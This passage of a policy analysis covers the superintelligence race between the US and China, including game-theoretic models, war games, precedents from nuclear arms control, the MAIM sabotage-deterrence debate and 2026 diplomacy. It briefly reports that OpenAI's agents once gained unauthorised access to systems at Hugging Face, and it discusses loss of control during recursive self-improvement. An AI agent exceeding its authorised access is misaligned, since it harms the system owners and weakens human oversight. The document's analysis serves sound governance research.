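| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that can see a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. More teams, more enmity and a smaller role for ability (a lower μ) all raise the risk.

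Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager returned to this question in 2024 with a model in which the better performer is likely but not certain to win. States race harder if they learn they are close, but can be more careful if they learn they are far apart. When a small lead does not decide the race, the added caution outweighs the harder racing, so public knowledge of where states stand makes the race safer.

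These findings weaken the case for inspection but don't defeat it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams cannot agree on anything, and their model considers knowledge of how capable a rival is, not whether it is keeping a promise. An inspector who reported only that a laboratory was within the limits would assure rivals that it was keeping its promise without giving them the dangerous knowledge of how capable it was. In practice the two are hard to separate, since anyone who checks the size of the next generation also learns how advanced it is.

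States would also make this choice many times. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Suppose c is 10, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Until AGI arrives, states that both hold back each earn 6 a round from ordinary AI, states that both race each earn 4, and a state that races alone earns 8. Each state threatens to race forever if the other races once. By the report's formula, restraint holds as long as the chance that AGI arrives in the next round is below 50%.

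This favours a slow path, with only a little progress in each round. However, each round must last at least as long as it takes to detect cheating. If inspectors need three years, few rounds may be left in which to punish anyone. Restraint would also weaken as superintelligence came within reach. If both states knew exactly which generation would be the last, each would expect the other to cheat in that one, and so would cheat in the generation before, and so on back to the start.

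### The size of the lead and of the prize

In Roussel and colleagues' two-state model, a clear lead can make the stronger state more willing to slow down and the weaker one the main obstacle. In one winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the other state races, because it would still win 62% of the time. The other state races because this raises its chances from 12% to 38%, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". If C is above 3.6, both states pause without needing much trust.

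Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued instead in 2024 that the United States should build up a healthy lead and then use part of it for safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him. When all competitors know each other's ability and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk of disaster and a lead of 1 means none.

But the United States would first have to race to gain that lead. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack while it fell behind. He also assumes that a government that had just won a race would want to use its lead to proceed cautiously. Both assumptions seem doubtful, although a state that already has a long lead could use it that way without racing further.

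Reducing the prize is safer than extending the lead. In the RAND example with c at 10, raising the second state's payoff from 20 to 70 lowers the gain from racing alone from 20 to 7.5. That is less than c, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt even though the states fear AI no more than before. Tan also finds that sharing enough of the prize eliminates the suicide region. However, the states must believe that the prize will be shared, and they may not trust a winner's promise to share it.

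Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for twice the loss that ruin would cause one player, because each player otherwise ignores the other's loss. A government could impose this liability on its companies, but no court could impose it on the United States or China, and after the worst disasters nobody would be left to collect damages.

Better safety methods can tempt a cautious state to go ahead, and they can also change the game between two states. Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share methods for keeping AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But if better methods cut c from 30 to 15, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, and two states that each got 60 by holding back would now race and get 45 each. States that were going to race anyway would get 45 instead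 of 30. Sharing safety methods is therefore clearly good if states are already racing, but it could undermine an agreement to hold back unless the agreement also makes cheating easy to detect.

### What players do in simulations

Formal models assume rational states, while role-playing games show how people behave when they play the part of one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI. The players found cooperation very hard. In most games, states raced each other through their companies, and sometimes companies raced one another while governments ignored the danger. In nearly all of these races, a dice roll decided whether humanity survived. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and then agreed on treaties with strict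 verification. According to Katzke and Futerman, states that fell behind regularly went to war.

This fits the sceptical argument better than the hopeful models, but it is weak evidence. The designers decided how powerful and how dangerous the technology would be. Players cannot build trust over years in a game that lasts an afternoon, and they probably take risks that they would not take if their families' lives were at stake. The sessions are most useful for showing a route to step five that the models leave out, in which governments never choose to race but fail to restrain their companies.

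*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which participants face a national security crisis and advise a simulated American National Security Advisor. Exercises like this can show what the United States would need to respond well. They are less suited to testing whether two rivals would restrain each other, because that requires a second team with its own secrets and fears.

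### What states have given up before

Past cases resemble each of the games. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which has been a great success, states agreed to cut back chemicals that were useful in refrigerators and spray cans but destroyed the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to the United States would far exceed the costs even if it acted alone. Restraint was worthwhile whatever other states did, as in the last column of Roussel and colleagues' results.

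The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 looks more like a stag hunt. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, which were ruinously expensive and easy to count. The navies then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited much less. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against ballistic missiles, because each feared that such defences would only make the other build more missiles. That treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. In both cases states could see whether their rivals complied, and a state that cheated would have needed years to gain much.

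The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to superintelligence. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to build it. President Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and ordered the work to continue. In 1952, before the first test, Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, urged a ban on testing such bombs. Other countries could have detected a test from far away, so the ban would have needed few inspectors. The United States tested its bomb that November, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon the following year.

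Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on anyway. If he was right, Truman was already in a race, much as in Tan's model. Good verification was not enough here, because each side expected the other to want the weapon more than the agreement.

Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why such agreements are rare. A state must reveal enough to prove that it complies, but not so much that it becomes easier to attack. Agreements are easiest for weapons that look different from civilian technology and are not integrated into the rest of the economy. Battleships meet both conditions, but AI in general meets neither. A slow recursion would come closer to meeting them if states confined it to a few declared sites.

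No state in these precedents was asked to give up a technology it expected to decide its survival. The precedents do suggest that states can hold back when cheating is slow and visible, so a slow path with small steps is more plausible than a single promise never to build superintelligence.

### States and companies outside the deal

A third party makes restraint harder, even if it is weak. If A is 90% sure that each rival will hold back, and each decides independently, A can be 81% sure that two will both hold back, 73% sure of three and 66% sure of four. On the RAND payoffs with c at 30, A needs to be 67% sure, so it could hold back with three rivals but not with four. This is a large simplification because it treats each extra rival as equally dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues' five-team race also suggests that more rivals make restraint harder.

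Even an effective agreement with the main rival might not be enough to stop a state from building superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers that outcome equally bad, so it goes ahead. Suppose a treaty cut the Chinese chance to 3%, but a company in another country still had a 9% chance of building one. The chance that at least one of them would succeed would be about 12%, and the United States would still prefer to go ahead.

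Companies inside the treaty states are easier to slow than rival states, because each government could order all of its companies to slow down at once, whereas nobody can give rival states such an order. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a harder problem. Axios reports that they are closing the gap with the best American models and moving beyond the control of any one company or government. Limiting the chips that outsiders can buy would help, though less each year as software improves.

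An advantage of slow progress over a halt is that the treaty states would keep their lead for longer. Suppose an outsider is three years behind them and moves at today's pace. If the treaty states stop completely, the outsider catches up in three years. If they continue at half of today's pace, it needs six years, and they could still speed up if it came too close. But the outsider would also know that they could speed up, and the treaty states would have to convince each other that they would do so only against somebody else.

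## Whether the threat of sabotage would hold states to a slow path

No court or police force could make the United States or China keep a treaty on slow progress. If one of them broke it, the other could complain, withdraw or start racing too, but by then it might be too far behind for any of this to help. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the states would stop violations themselves by sabotaging the offending project.

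Each power can disable the other's projects, so neither dares to rush. Each also has a reason to accept inspection, because a rival has less cause to attack a project it can see is harmless. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests this standoff may be the default, since states that find sabotage easy could resort to it without any agreement.

The possible responses escalate from espionage and covert interference to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres and hostilities that spread beyond AI. A state can use the milder responses to show a rival how seriously it objects and give it a chance to back down.

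To keep this stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states explain in advance what would provoke them, keep discussing the limits as the technology changes, and open their data centres to inspection. States should also build large data centres far from cities, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that they should avoid fortifying them in ways a rival would see as a drastic escalation. Security should aim first to keep terrorists away from model weights, since keeping out a superpower would be far harder. A government that followed this advice would deliberately leave one of its most valuable industries exposed to its main rival.

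### What the threat has to outweigh

Suppose that a successful rush to superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, a place on the slow path is worth S, and rivals would stop a rush with probability q. If a failed rush is worth nothing, rushing pays when

(1 − q) × 100 > S

If a state gets 50 from holding back (S = 50), rivals need at least a 50% chance of stopping its rush to deter it. If S is 20, they need at least an 80% chance, and if the state gets nothing by holding back, only certain failure would deter it.

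Hendrycks and Khoja respond to an objection of this last kind, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. The objection is that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well keep going. This is a strong objection to using sabotage to enforce a ban. It is weaker against a slow path, because a state that holds back keeps its programme and receives a share of the benefits. The more valuable that share is, the less reliable sabotage has to be to hold states to the path.

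Rivals could also threaten to damage things outside the AI project. In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which leaves the state worse off even if the attempt succeeds. With S at 20, rivals who threatened a punishment worth 50 would need only a 30% chance of stopping the rush, instead of 80%. But denial is usually more stable, and a state that had just acquired superintelligence might be able to avoid the punishment.

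### Noticing a dangerous project

For the threat of sabotage to work, rivals must notice a dangerous project in time, distinguish it from ordinary AI work, be able to disable it for long enough and be willing to try. The state behind the project must also believe that its rivals meet these conditions.

Abecassis doubts that states would have time to stop a recursion, in which automated researchers develop better AI. It might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, and waiting until automated researchers are at work leaves almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If those projections prove too optimistic, they say, inspection could help states enforce limits that apply earlier and leave a wider margin for error.

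Dangerous work is also hard to distinguish by its purpose. A company that trains a model to write better business software will probably also get a better AI researcher, and the company can improve the model considerably after training. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test where that limit lies. However, a state can easily stay well away from that limit, whereas every leading AI developer is moving toward automated research as part of its normal business.

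States are meant to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis calls this circular. He suggests that states could avoid this problem by threatening other assets, though he regards this as an unprecedented form of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage, which is fairly easy while most laboratories have lax security, and add inspections later. That seems a reasonable way to begin, but it gives states a reason to want their rivals' laboratories to stay insecure.

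Mistakes could be as dangerous as missed violations. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, repeats its warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that their precautions would reduce it.

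A slow path also leaves more years for a mistake. Suppose the United States and China each have a 2% chance per year of mistaking the other's lawful project for a forbidden one. At half of today's pace, twenty doublings of software efficiency would take 25 years, and the chance of at least one mistake in that time would be 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If inspection reduced each state's yearly chance to 0.2%, the 25-year chance would fall to about 10%. Not every mistake would lead to an attack, but the difference shows how much a long standoff would depend on good inspection.

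### Disabling it for long enough

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and AI chips are spread among more sites and owners than the centrifuges were. In war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly.

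Mazarr considers a larger attack impossible without nuclear weapons, because it would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other country. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development relies on a few enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also argue that protecting these data centres and their chip supply would take a state so much time and effort that it would fall behind.

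How much damage sabotage would have to do depends on how well recursive self-improvement runs on fewer chips. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast as today, an attack that destroyed 90% of their chips could still leave the project progressing at one to three times today's pace. The model would survive too, because its weights can fit on an ordinary hard disk and the developer could keep copies anywhere.

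If sabotage only delayed superintelligence, that would be less of a failure for a slow path than for a ban. If attacks stopped work for half of every year, a rush that would have taken three years would take six. But a race slowed by sabotage would have none of the supervision that the slow path requires. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, adds that China might insert hidden flaws in American models, or claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust them. That might deter a government that wanted AI for its weapons, but hidden flaws would be very dangerous in a system that people were already struggling to control.

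### Being willing, and seeming so

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney mainly doubt whether anyone would carry out the threat. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre would be a much greater provocation. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States might also think China was bluffing.

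Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the real act of aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and compare the threat of sabotage to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. China is a less encouraging precedent. In 1963, President Kennedy's officials discussed attacking its nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. The United States did not attack, although China had no bomb yet, and China tested one the following year.

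Mazarr doubts that leaders will face such a choice. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will on the rest. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the original paper as an example of hype about what AI will do to deterrence. If Mazarr and Lonergan are right, states have less reason to attack a rival's project, but they would also gain less from rushing.

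Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that all three will happen, though they are one researcher's judgements. A slow path would also require the standoff to last for years or decades, which Delaney thinks would depend crucially on verification.

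### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear deterrence and MAIM both rely on shared vulnerability. Neither side can protect what it values most, so both have a reason to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find most of them missing or doubtful for AI.

| Nuclear deterrence | AI projects, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Response from Hendrycks and Khoja |
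|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is a clear line | Progress has no such line | Vague limits can deter |
| States can see an attack coming | Projects may be secret or hard to judge | Frontier data centres are large and hot |
| States know who attacked | AI attacks may be hard to trace | Sabotage can deter even if nobody traces it |
| The means of retaliation survive | Unclear | The threat does not depend on retaliation |
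| Retaliation works | Sabotage may fail | Projects are currently vulnerable |
| Weapons rarely escape control | AI might | This gives even allies a reason for concern |
| Both sides understand the standoff | Not yet | Norms will adapt |

The reply about retaliation is correct but incomplete. The most important difference from the Cold War is that under MAIM a leader has to strike before the rival finishes its project, on whatever evidence is available. Cold War leaders could keep the peace by doing nothing, because neither side could gain by striking first. Mazarr says this requirement to strike inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. A sabotaged project can also restart from its saved weights, so a state might have to attack repeatedly, risking war each time.

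Some strategists at RAND draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War and want AI infrastructure to be hard to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also disperse and protect its data centres, improve its intelligence and keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend resilience and measures to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and say that their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI. These plans might well make war less likely, but protecting data centres would also make it safer for a state to break a treaty, so a slow path that adopted these plans would need a means of enforcement other than the threat of sabotage.

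### A recursion that rivals would leave alone

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion most clearly justifies sabotage, but the slow path also ends in a recursion. In satellite images, the supervised laboratory would look just like the project that states had threatened to attack.

The partners could distinguish the laboratory from a bid for strategic monopoly mainly by preventing it from giving any of them a lead. Delaney notes that China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's. Each new generation of AI would therefore have to reach the main powers at the same time. A laboratory that shared its results a year late would look much more like a bid for monopoly, even if it admitted many inspectors.

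A slow path should also differ physically from a rush. Confining the research to a few declared sites would make inspection easier and show rivals where the work was. The partners would leave those sites unfortified, so that each could still disable the work if the others seized it. If a state fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of its hostile intentions.

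Equal access to superintelligence would not remove the danger of losing control of it, and that danger gives even an ally a reason for sabotage. The partners would need to agree on a limit to that risk and have the power to halt the work without an attack.

States outside the arrangement might also see it as a monopoly shared by the United States and China. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A supervised recursion would be safer if Russia had some access to the inspections and results.

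Even a well-supervised project becomes more threatening as it advances. Nuclear experts use "breakout time" for the time a state would need, after abandoning its limits, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Suppose a decisive lead in AI equals three years of progress at today's pace. If a state that broke out could move at twice today's pace, its rivals would have 18 months to respond. At ten times the pace, they would have less than four months, and at 30 times, about five weeks. Even if the permitted pace stays the same, each generation of researchers increases the pace a state could reach if it broke out. An escalation ladder with four month-long steps would therefore be useful early in a recursion but too slow later.

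### When less compute is enough

Sabotage is easiest when a dangerous project needs an enormous data centre. If software efficiency continues to triple each year, work that now takes 100,000 chips will need only about 410 in five years. At half today's pace, it would still need about 6,400. A slow path would therefore preserve deterrence for longer as well as delay superintelligence, provided the limits also applied to research outside the declared sites.

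A project with 410 chips might only match an old model, and if everyone else had advanced, that would hardly be a bid for dominance. But on the slow path, the most advanced legal models would be closer to that old model, so a small secret project would have less catching up to do.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states would have only the threat of missile attacks left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that states could agree to keep compute centralised even when they no longer had to, and could threaten to sabotage any large underground data centre during construction. These measures would prolong the standoff but would not help against a project using a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. Abecassis would move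 the limits to an earlier stage, such as chip production, which rivals can monitor more easily.

### Penalties short of sabotage

States that want to enforce a slow path could first try measures that carry less risk of war than sabotage. They differ most in how quickly they work and in whether they affect the chips that a cheating state already has.

| Measure | Time before it has much effect | Effect on existing chips | Main drawback |
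|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending benefits | Minutes for AI access, longer for income | None | The excluded state may start racing |
| Stopping chip supplies | A year or more | None | The excluded state may build its own factories |
| Economic sanctions | Often years | None | They also hurt those who impose them |
| Withholding chip licences | Hours | Stops chips that have the locks | Governments could misuse the locks in a crisis |
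| Sabotage | Days to months | Disables some | It may start a war |

Sanctions have a mixed record. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, but the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 in 1997 and accepted only five as successes. Western sanctions began to cut deeply into Iran's oil sales in 2012, and Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015. Three years would be too long to wait if a rival had begun unsupervised recursive self-improvement. The United States and China would also be much more expensive to sanction than Iran.

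Stopping chip supplies is better suited to AI because so few companies can make advanced chips. If a state started with as many chips as a rival but got no new ones, while everyone else's stock grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would have 30% of the rival's stock after one year and 9% after two. That would be a serious penalty on a path lasting decades, but it would do little against a state that already had enough chips for a breakout of four months. Stopping supplies also depends on who controls the factories, so the United States and its allies could do it to China much more easily than China could do it to them.

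Exclusion from the benefits is the easiest penalty to match to the seriousness of a violation. A state that reported its chips late might lose a month's access to the newest model, and one that hid a data centre might lose its payments for a year. Sabotage would be far too dangerous a response to a late report, and if states knew that nobody would carry out the threat over small violations, they would be tempted to commit many of them. But a state that expected to reach superintelligence alone would not care much about losing access or income. To stop such a state, the partners would still need sabotage or locks on the chips, and locks are much less likely to start a war.

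## Whether relations between the United States and China allow it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang place their slow recursion in a period of détente, which means an easing of tension between states that remain rivals. The usual example is the early 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Friendly ceremonies are poor evidence of détente, so it is better to look for signs that an outsider can check:

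- The two governments talk regularly, and the talks survive a quarrel.
- They notify each other of dangerous incidents under agreed rules.
- Each lets outsiders inspect something it would rather keep private.
- They relax their controls on technology.
- They keep limits that cost them something.

States can talk and report accidents to each other while racing as fast as they can. Supervising recursive self-improvement depends mainly on inspection and on limits that require states to give something up.

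### Beijing and Washington

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, starting in Beijing in May. Both governments then announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) finds that they meant different things by it. The White House emphasised Chinese purchases of aircraft and farm goods, and two new boards for disputes over trade and investment. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that stability also meant keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests". The most important of these is Taiwan, which the White House did not mention. In Liu's reading, the trade board leaves out AI and advanced chips.

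AI safety did come up around the summit. Lizzi Lee, a specialist on China's economy, explains why in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. When Anthropic gave only a limited group access to its Mythos model, Chinese officials first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. They later worried that American companies could build powerful tools for cyberattack, withhold them from China and leave its networks exposed. This worry gives Beijing its own reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication. But Lee also expects Beijing to speed up work on AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leapfrog the United States.

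The second meeting, in Washington in September, produced the year's main agreement on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the governments to contact each other about incidents. The Chinese text, also quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, but it calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the American title does not mean that the governments are discussing superintelligence.

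It is unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

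With a threshold like that, a recursion could begin without anyone using the channel, because a laboratory that handed its research over to AIs would have had no accident and harmed nobody. The domestic reporting rules might be more useful than the channel, because a government that already made companies report accidents could also make them report how much of their research AI does.

### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

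The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account in the state newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super", and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody has explained what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

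Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was more specific. He said in an interview that the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. These accounts are compatible, but only the US government has publicly described the military understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or how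 much a human would have to do.

The idea has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend this to other major operations, which would be a real advance if the two sides wrote it down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Human control would then have the same weakness as in a laboratory where staff approve research they no longer follow. But the understanding covers only how armies use AI, so a state could keep to it while running an unsupervised recursion.

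Before the summit, VOA reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would probably take place around the same time. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the round had taken place. The leaders could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December, however, he told reporters only that China would have some kind of representation there, according to *Τραμπ* on the Greek site myportal.gr. Trade may well take up most of any meeting, because the two countries still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and decide whether to extend their trade truce.

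### Chips and the trade truce

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The new rule took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

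The United States is loosening some of its controls. It licenses sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. It still withholds the more advanced Blackwell chips, but Trump has suggested allowing them in two or three years, once something better has replaced them. Yet Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips. Lee describes Chinese officials delaying earlier purchases while they argued about dependence on American technology.

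These controls would both help and hinder the supervisors of a recursion. Licences leave a record of where American chips go, which would help to build an international register. But the controls also give China a stronger reason to make chips in its own factories, and a register would be badly incomplete if inspectors could not enter those factories. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence, called in November for less reliance on foreign technology, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces that, the two powers could hardly place important data centres in third countries as a guarantee of good behaviour, an option that Scher and colleagues discuss.

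The trade truce is the nearest thing the two countries have to a limit that requires each to give up something it wants. In September 2025 the United States began to apply its export restrictions to firms owned by companies on its blacklist. A month later China retaliated with broad restrictions of its own on rare earths, which many electronic and military products need. Both sides then suspended these measures under a truce that now lasts until 10 January 2027, so rivals evidently can restrain themselves in 2026. But each can see immediately if the other breaks the truce, and can retaliate within weeks. If one country secretly used AI to build better AI, the other might not be able to do either.

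### What Washington wants to slow

Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The same week, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that remark, Trump's condition that regulation must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and his statement that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent himself sees no conflict between guardrails and rivalry. He says that agreeing on the role of humans in military decisions has nothing to do with competition, and that "We must stay ahead" in the AI race.

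These positions are consistent if guardrails restrict what states do with AI but not how fast they develop it. But a slow recursion requires a limit on speed. Trump's remark about winning is also the first premise of the argument for racing, and he shows little sign of thinking that the danger of the race outweighs the prize. His interest in safety could still lead him to accept a limit on speed, particularly after another serious accident.

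Congress may move in a different direction. The Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, and some members want a halt. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders also renewed his warnings. Both were responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path".

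Ansari and Sanders do not speak for their whole party. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says in the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Democrats are also signalling that they will press for stricter controls on chip exports. A bill before Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit says this would probably be a "pretty big red line" for Beijing. The new Congress could therefore try to slow American companies while making an agreement with China harder to reach. Its bills would also need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, which neither party has.

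### What Beijing wants to slow

Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control is the closest the Chinese leadership has publicly come to the concern behind the proposal, but it is not a commitment to go slowly. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI slips out of control?") by Zhong Yan (2026). Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. He or she recommended speeding up governance while developing AI, and by no means refusing to develop it, and also accused the United States of paying too little attention to safety.

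On 16 November, the day of the new chip rule, *Qiushi* published an article with a stronger warning, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the article and the reactions to it. Matt Sheehan, an American scholar of Chinese AI policy, considers its language on existential risk the strongest to have appeared in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If he is right, Chinese officials who want to discuss a supervised recursion can now do so without seeming to repeat a foreign concern.

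Others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Its key phrase, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and the article does not call for slowing down. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of June essays in *Hongqi Wengao*, a magazine from the same publisher as *Qiushi*, gives some support to this more cautious reading. One contributor, Yang Jianlei, describes AI as a tool and not a "digital life", and says panic about machines replacing people is a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgement. The publisher evidently prints different opinions, so one article is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks.

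The two essays may also reflect a real change of mind, since the Hugging Face attack happened between them. The case for going slowly had already appeared in official media in January, when *People's Daily* interviewed the scientist Zeng Yi about superintelligence. China Daily carried the exchange in English a month later as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and does not make policy, but an official who favoured slow progress could cite Chinese arguments for it.

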